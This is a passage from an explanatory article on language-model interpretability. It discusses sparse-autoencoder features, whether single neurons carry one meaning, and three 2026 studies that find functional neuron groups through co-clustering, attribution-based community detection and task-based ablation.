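where *b* is a constant list, each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength for the current input. Training penalises both the error and the number of active features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment on a text model with 512 neurons, in which researchers tried between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. The neurons were hard to understand, but the features each appeared to have one specific meaning.

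A map of features has one point per feature. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, placed the points by the features' directions but grouped them by when the features were active. They used about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model:

1. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens.
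2. For every pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two lists of yes-or-no values.
3. They clustered the features by these correlations, without using the directions.
4. They drew a t-SNE map of the directions and coloured each feature by its cluster.

With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text, and the two occupied different parts of the map. With three clusters, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these regions "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

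The layout and the colours come from different data, which makes this a better test than colouring a map by the activations that produced it. Li and colleagues also ran two checks that didn't use the map. They clustered the features again by direction, and the two clusterings matched 954 standard deviations better than shuffled clusters did. They then trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. With so many features, though, even a weak relationship can be this far from chance, so these figures don't measure how sharply the lobes are separated.

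The lobes also seem to reflect topics more than computations. A feature for closing brackets and one for variable names may both be active in the same 256 tokens of code even though they do different jobs. Li and colleagues did not remove a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

Researchers in the same study also looked for pairs of words with parallel differences, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. At first they found mostly noise. In the model's earliest layer, the strongest direction of variation followed word length, which hid the relationship between countries and capitals. The pairs formed much clearer clusters when the researchers kept only the directions that best separated known relationships. This improvement is partly expected, since the method uses the relationship labels, but it shows how an irrelevant property can dominate a map.

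A single feature may also cover only part of a concept. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a language model can represent a quantity such as the year as a curve, with different features covering different stretches of it. A cluster of features could therefore represent parts of one concept rather than several related concepts.

### Do single units have one meaning?

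In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

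One of Cammarata's examples is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had treated it as a standard case of a unit that mixes unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

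Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to mix concepts by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it learns. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error, about 4 percentage points either way, is too small to explain the increase. But the tools and the criterion have also changed, and the 90% figure is for a different, much newer model, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi also points out.

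Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Whether the neuron for "diy" has a single meaning depends on the definition. By Cammarata's criterion it has one job with an offshoot, but a stricter researcher could count the letters and the phrase separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the stricter approach, using language models to split a neuron's behaviour into separate clusters of meaning, such as causation and the use of prepositions.

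Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for tracing a language model's computations. This supports studying neurons in a way that depends less on how people describe them. If the result holds widely, researchers may not need an autoencoder to get a compact description of those computations.

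Nanda also doubts that partly understanding each neuron guarantees a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. The rotated two-unit network is a simple example. Unit 1 is positive only for thin sevens and negative only for thick zeros, while unit 2 is positive only for thick sevens and negative only for thin zeros. Each unit has exactly one meaning when positive and one when negative, but neither unit represents only the digit or only the thickness.

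GPT-2 XL could be a real example. Cammarata finds one main meaning in most of its sampled neurons, while Saha and colleagues couldn't separate syntax from semantics by choosing units. But the two results may concern different parts of the model. Saha and colleagues averaged a layer's output over all tokens, and the coordinates of that output are probably not the neurons Cammarata examined.

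## Finding neuron groups in large language models

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, has 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons in its feed-forward part (also called the MLP). Unlike the attention part, the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Recording the neurons in 30 of the layers for ten million prompts would produce 4.3 trillion numbers, about 25,000 times as many as the Meyes matrix contains. The neurons in those 30 layers form 92 billion pairs.

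UMAP can map 430,000 neurons, but a group of ten would be invisible on the map, and most of each neuron's true neighbours would not appear near it. Researchers therefore group neurons using the activation matrix itself, or a graph of how neurons are related, and use a map only to illustrate the result.

### Dividing neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for neuron groups in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 7,000 texts from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each neuron and text, they averaged the absolute activation over all tokens. They z-scored these averages for each neuron, so a positive value means the neuron was more active on that text than usual.

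Yu and colleagues used co-clustering, which divides the neurons and the texts at the same time, whereas ordinary clustering compares two neurons across all texts. Each of the *K* resulting modules pairs a set of neurons with the set of texts on which they are most active. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The algorithm does not take the categories as input.

The score for a division is the product of two numbers:

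score = density × balance

Density is the average activation over all neuron-text pairs that share a module. On its own, it would reward tiny modules made up of a few extreme values, so the second factor favours modules of similar size. If module *k* has *u*ₖ neurons and *s*ₖ texts,

balance = *K* / Σₖ [1 / (*u*ₖ*s*ₖ)]

This is the harmonic mean of the number of neuron-text pairs in each module, which a single small module pulls down sharply. For example, ten neurons and ten texts could form two modules in these ways:

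| First module | Second module | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 neurons, 5 texts | 5 neurons, 5 texts | 25 |
| 9 neurons, 1 text | 1 neuron, 9 texts | 9 |
| 9 neurons, 9 texts | 1 neuron, 1 text | 2 |

To beat the equal division, the one in the second row would need a density at least 2.8 times as high.

Trying every possible division is out of the question, so the algorithm improves one step by step:

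1. Start from a rough division, such as one made by *k*-means.
2. Keep the texts where they are. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for each text.
4. Repeat both steps until nothing moves.

No move lowers the score, but the algorithm may stop at a division that only a larger change would improve. The result can therefore depend on the starting point, as with *k*-means.

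Yu and colleagues compared their method with several standard ones, including *k*-means on activations reduced by PCA. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model with ten modules. Balance and score are in millions.

| Method | Density | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and *k*-means | 0.747 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.570 | 21.7 | 12.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.784 | 26.5 | 20.8 |

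The higher score is unsurprising, because only their method is designed to maximise it. Most of the advantage over *k*-means comes from balance, which is 54% higher, while density is only 5% higher. A more balanced division isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no obvious reason for a language model's functions to all use a similar number of neurons.

### Testing the modules on new texts

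Yu and colleagues also ran a more independent test on 1,400 texts that they had not used to form the modules. They trained a linear classifier to predict each text's category from the average activation of each module. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right for 74.3% of the texts, compared with 69.1% for modules from *k*-means, 72.6% for those from hierarchical clustering and 14% for guessing. Their method gave the highest accuracy for all three models and every number of modules tested, although its lead over *k*-means in this model fell to less than 3 percentage points with 20 modules.

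The modules therefore contain information about the kind of text, and somewhat more than the alternatives do. A comparison with ten random groups of neurons would show how much of the 74.3% depends on the grouping. The test also doesn't show whether the model needs a module to process its texts, because Yu and colleagues didn't remove any.

Researchers named the modules by giving a language model the texts that activated each one most and asking what those texts had in common. In an example with five modules, the answers included short and direct queries, non-English text, creative writing and competitive programming. Some of these names describe the format or language of a text rather than a computation.

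Yu and colleagues also mapped the neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, coloured by module. Programming, mathematics and science were always near each other, and linguistics and translation were often in the middle. The researchers interpret the middle modules as core abilities that many domains use. But neurons can be in the middle for other reasons. On a PCA map, for example, neurons that follow neither of the first two components also appear there. The modules and the map also come from the same activations, so we would expect the colours to form regions.

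Maps with 10, 15 and 20 modules suggested a hierarchy. The 10-module map had a general writing module, while the 20-module map had separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The algorithm doesn't build finer modules by splitting coarser ones, so this would be interesting if the same neurons were involved. Counting how many neurons in the three smaller modules were also in the general one would test this better than comparing the modules' names.

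### Attribution scores

A neuron can be very active on a text without affecting what the model predicts, like unit B in the invented three-unit network. An attribution score estimates the effect of removing a neuron without actually removing it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used such scores to find groups in Llama-3.1-8B. If *h* is a neuron's activation at the last token of a prompt, and *p* is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely to come next, the neuron's score is

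| *h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h* |

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which log *p* changes with the activation *h*. Multiplying the gradient by *h* estimates how much log *p* would fall if the activation were set to zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a score of 0.6, so removing the neuron should multiply the probability by about *e*⁻⁰·⁶ = 0.55. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every neuron.

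For the invented network's output sum on a seven, the same calculation gives 2 × 3 = 6 for A and 2 × 0 = 0 for B, so the score distinguishes the two units, which correlation does not.

The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which often isn't true for large changes. For example, if the model gives a token a probability near 1, a small change to any neuron hardly affects that probability, and all scores are close to zero. Shilov and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the ranking of the scores. For each prompt, they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which leaves 150 neurons instead of 430,080 activations.

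They checked the scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Sheridan Feucht and others had already linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 for ordinary sums, and 14 of the 15 known neurons for sums about weekdays.

In a separate experiment with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other scores. They then counted the prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 groups passed their ablation tests:

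| How neurons were selected | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Successful groups with their members shuffled | 2.9% |

Groups based on the most active neurons did no better than shuffled groups, which is a serious reason to doubt that neurons that are active together have a joint effect. However, this doesn't directly test unit-level maps, which are based on each neuron's activations across all inputs rather than on the most active neurons for each input.

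### From lists of neurons to communities

Shilov and colleagues next built a graph linking pairs of neurons that often appear on the same lists. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to include particular behaviours.

Raw counts would mostly connect neurons that appear on many lists, so each edge has a *z*-score that compares the number of shared lists with the number expected by chance from the neurons' individual frequencies. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million lists. By chance, they would share about 10 lists, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they share 500, the *z*-score is (500 − 10) / 3.2, or about 150. Two neurons that each appear on a million lists would share about 100,000 by chance. If they share 100,500, the excess is slightly larger, but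 the *z*-score is only about 1.8. Shilov and colleagues kept edges with a *z*-score of at least 8 and at least five shared lists.

Community detection then divides the graph into groups whose members have strong edges to each other. In the version used here, the score of a division is

Σ [*e* − γ*n*(*n* − 1) / 2]

where the sum runs over all groups, *n* is the number of neurons in a group and *e* is the total weight of the edges inside it. Every pair in a group costs γ, the resolution, so larger values of γ produce smaller groups. For example, take two sets of three neurons, with edges of weight 100 within each set and 40 between them:

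| γ | All six together | Two groups of three | Six separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | **480** | 408 | 0 |
| 64 | 0 | **216** | 0 |
| 128 | −960 | −168 | **0** |

The same graph gives one group, two groups or none, depending on γ. The Leiden algorithm looks for a high-scoring division by moving single neurons between groups, then treating each group as one point and moving those points. It also makes sure the members of each group are well connected.

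Shilov and colleagues ran community detection at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. A neuron belongs to one community at each resolution, but communities from different resolutions can overlap. They set aside 17 neurons they call "always on", which were on more than 20% of the lists, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

### Necessary and sufficient

Each community then had to pass three tests on another ten million prompts. In each test, the researchers set some activations at the last token to zero and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%.

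| Test | Neurons set to zero | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's own neurons in the tested layers | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All neurons in those layers except the "always on" ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All neurons in those layers except the community and the "always on" ones | At most 0.2 |

Without the layer test, a community could look sufficient in layers that hardly matter for the prompt.

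One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's first choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", chosen whether or not the community had passed its tests on them:

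| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control, since most neurons have little influence on the output for a given prompt. It is much more impressive that keeping only ten of 86,016 neurons had hardly any effect. Removing the six also did more damage than removing nearly all neurons in those layers, perhaps because the rest make wrong words more likely unless the six counteract them.

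Single-neuron ablation would have missed this community. The researchers tested it on 100 prompts by keeping each possible subset of the six neurons and removing all others in those layers except the "always on" ones. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six and no higher than 0.07 with any one missing. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raised it to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. The neurons partly substitute for one another, like the redundant pair A and B. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

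### What "explained" means

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if at least one community passes all three tests on it. By this standard, their communities explain 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single community has to pass for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve layers.

Passing the tests in one layer shows that a few neurons can replace that layer's feed-forward part at the last token. The other layers, the attention parts and the earlier tokens still work normally, and they may contribute most to the prediction. For an explained prompt, the researchers therefore have a compact account of only part of the computation.

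Some prompts also pass by chance, because the researchers test every unbroken stretch of a community's list of layers, and a list of twelve layers contains 78 stretches. The 2.9% for shuffled groups roughly indicates the size of this effect when one layer is enough.

Most communities have narrow functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them into classes by comparing predictions before and after each community was removed. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as suppressing a particular word. Grammar communities made up 2.9% but covered 15.3% of the prompts explained by the sorted communities, because rules such as using "an" before a vowel apply often. Another 3.7% were classed as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

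The remaining prompts may still have small groups. In "2+5=", some neurons may respond to the numbers before the last token, and the method can't find those. It may also miss behaviours that are rare in its prompts. The "an" neurons are easier to find and test than most because they are a common case with a clear rule.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) started from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain, rather than searching for unknown functions. They chose 8 language tasks, 20 formal ones (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 about the physical world and 9 about other people. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using only tasks that a model could do well.

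Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. After "The keys on the table", the verb should be "are", while after "The key on the table" it should be "is". A neuron's attribution score is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference for the original answer. A neuron that outputs 5 for both prompts scores 0, even if removing it would ruin every prediction. Shilov and colleagues' score would be high for such a neuron, which is why they had to set aside the ones that are always on.

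For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To measure the overlap between two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons at 12.9% and about 120 at 3.0%, compared with about 2 if the sets were random. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their selected neurons.

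Clustering the 46 tasks by these overlaps nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering by the similarity of the prompts' text gave at most 0.39, so differences in wording, such as physical tasks mentioning objects and social tasks mentioning feelings, don't seem to fully explain the result. Prompt format is harder to rule out, because seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones give the model two solved examples before the question. Comparing the overlap among these ten tasks with the overlap within each domain would show how much the format contributes.

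### Removing one task's neurons and testing another

Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They did this by replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt. In an addition task, for example, the neurons would receive their values for 86 + 16 while the model was answering 86 + 15.

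Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. Neurons from other domains are a better control than random neurons because they are all important for something. However, two thirds of the same-domain pairs are pairs of formal tasks, which had the largest loss, 32.0 points. The loss was 20.4 points for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and other-domain tasks was not statistically significant.

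The method of ablation also matters, because activations from the alternative prompt actively point to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the loss in percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains:

| Domain of the removed neurons | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
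| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern persists, but the model still does most of the tasks correctly when the neurons lose only their information. Other neurons probably carry enough of the same information to replace them.

The separation also weakens as the groups grow. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them, and removing a set lowers performance by 43.0 points within its domain and 16.6 points outside it. The results suggest that each domain has a small core of specialised neurons and also uses many neurons that it shares with other domains.

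Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. This goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that their assignment of tasks to brain networks is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists haven't recorded brain activity during many of those tasks. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* more cautiously likens the organisation of language models to the distributed organisation of bird and small mammal brains. It reports distinct clusters with different patterns of skills, but not the highly localised specialisation seen in some biological systems.

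### Three definitions of a group

The three studies all describe groups of neurons with a shared function, but they count different things:

| | Yu and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | High activity on the same texts | Influence on the same predictions | Influence on one chosen task |
| Typical size | Tens of thousands | 2 to 128 | 1,311 to 2,523 |
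| Can a neuron be in several groups? | No | Only at different resolutions | Yes |
| Functions chosen in advance? | No | No | Yes |
| Removal tested? | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether the "an" neurons count as a group depends on the definition. They probably respond to the word in texts about any subject, so averaging over whole texts would not clearly link them to programming or creative writing. Yu and colleagues' algorithm would still have to assign each of them to a module, and it could put them in six different ones. Han and colleagues would find them only if one of their tasks depended on choosing a word after "an".

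A module for programming, however, is far larger than Shilov and colleagues' limit of 128 neurons per community. It might contain hundreds of their communities, which are active in the same texts but have unrelated functions, such as closing brackets or completing commands. Running both methods on one model would show whether each small community lies within a single large module or spans several.

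All three methods also assign whole neurons to groups, so they can't separate functions that share neurons, as in the rotated two-unit network.
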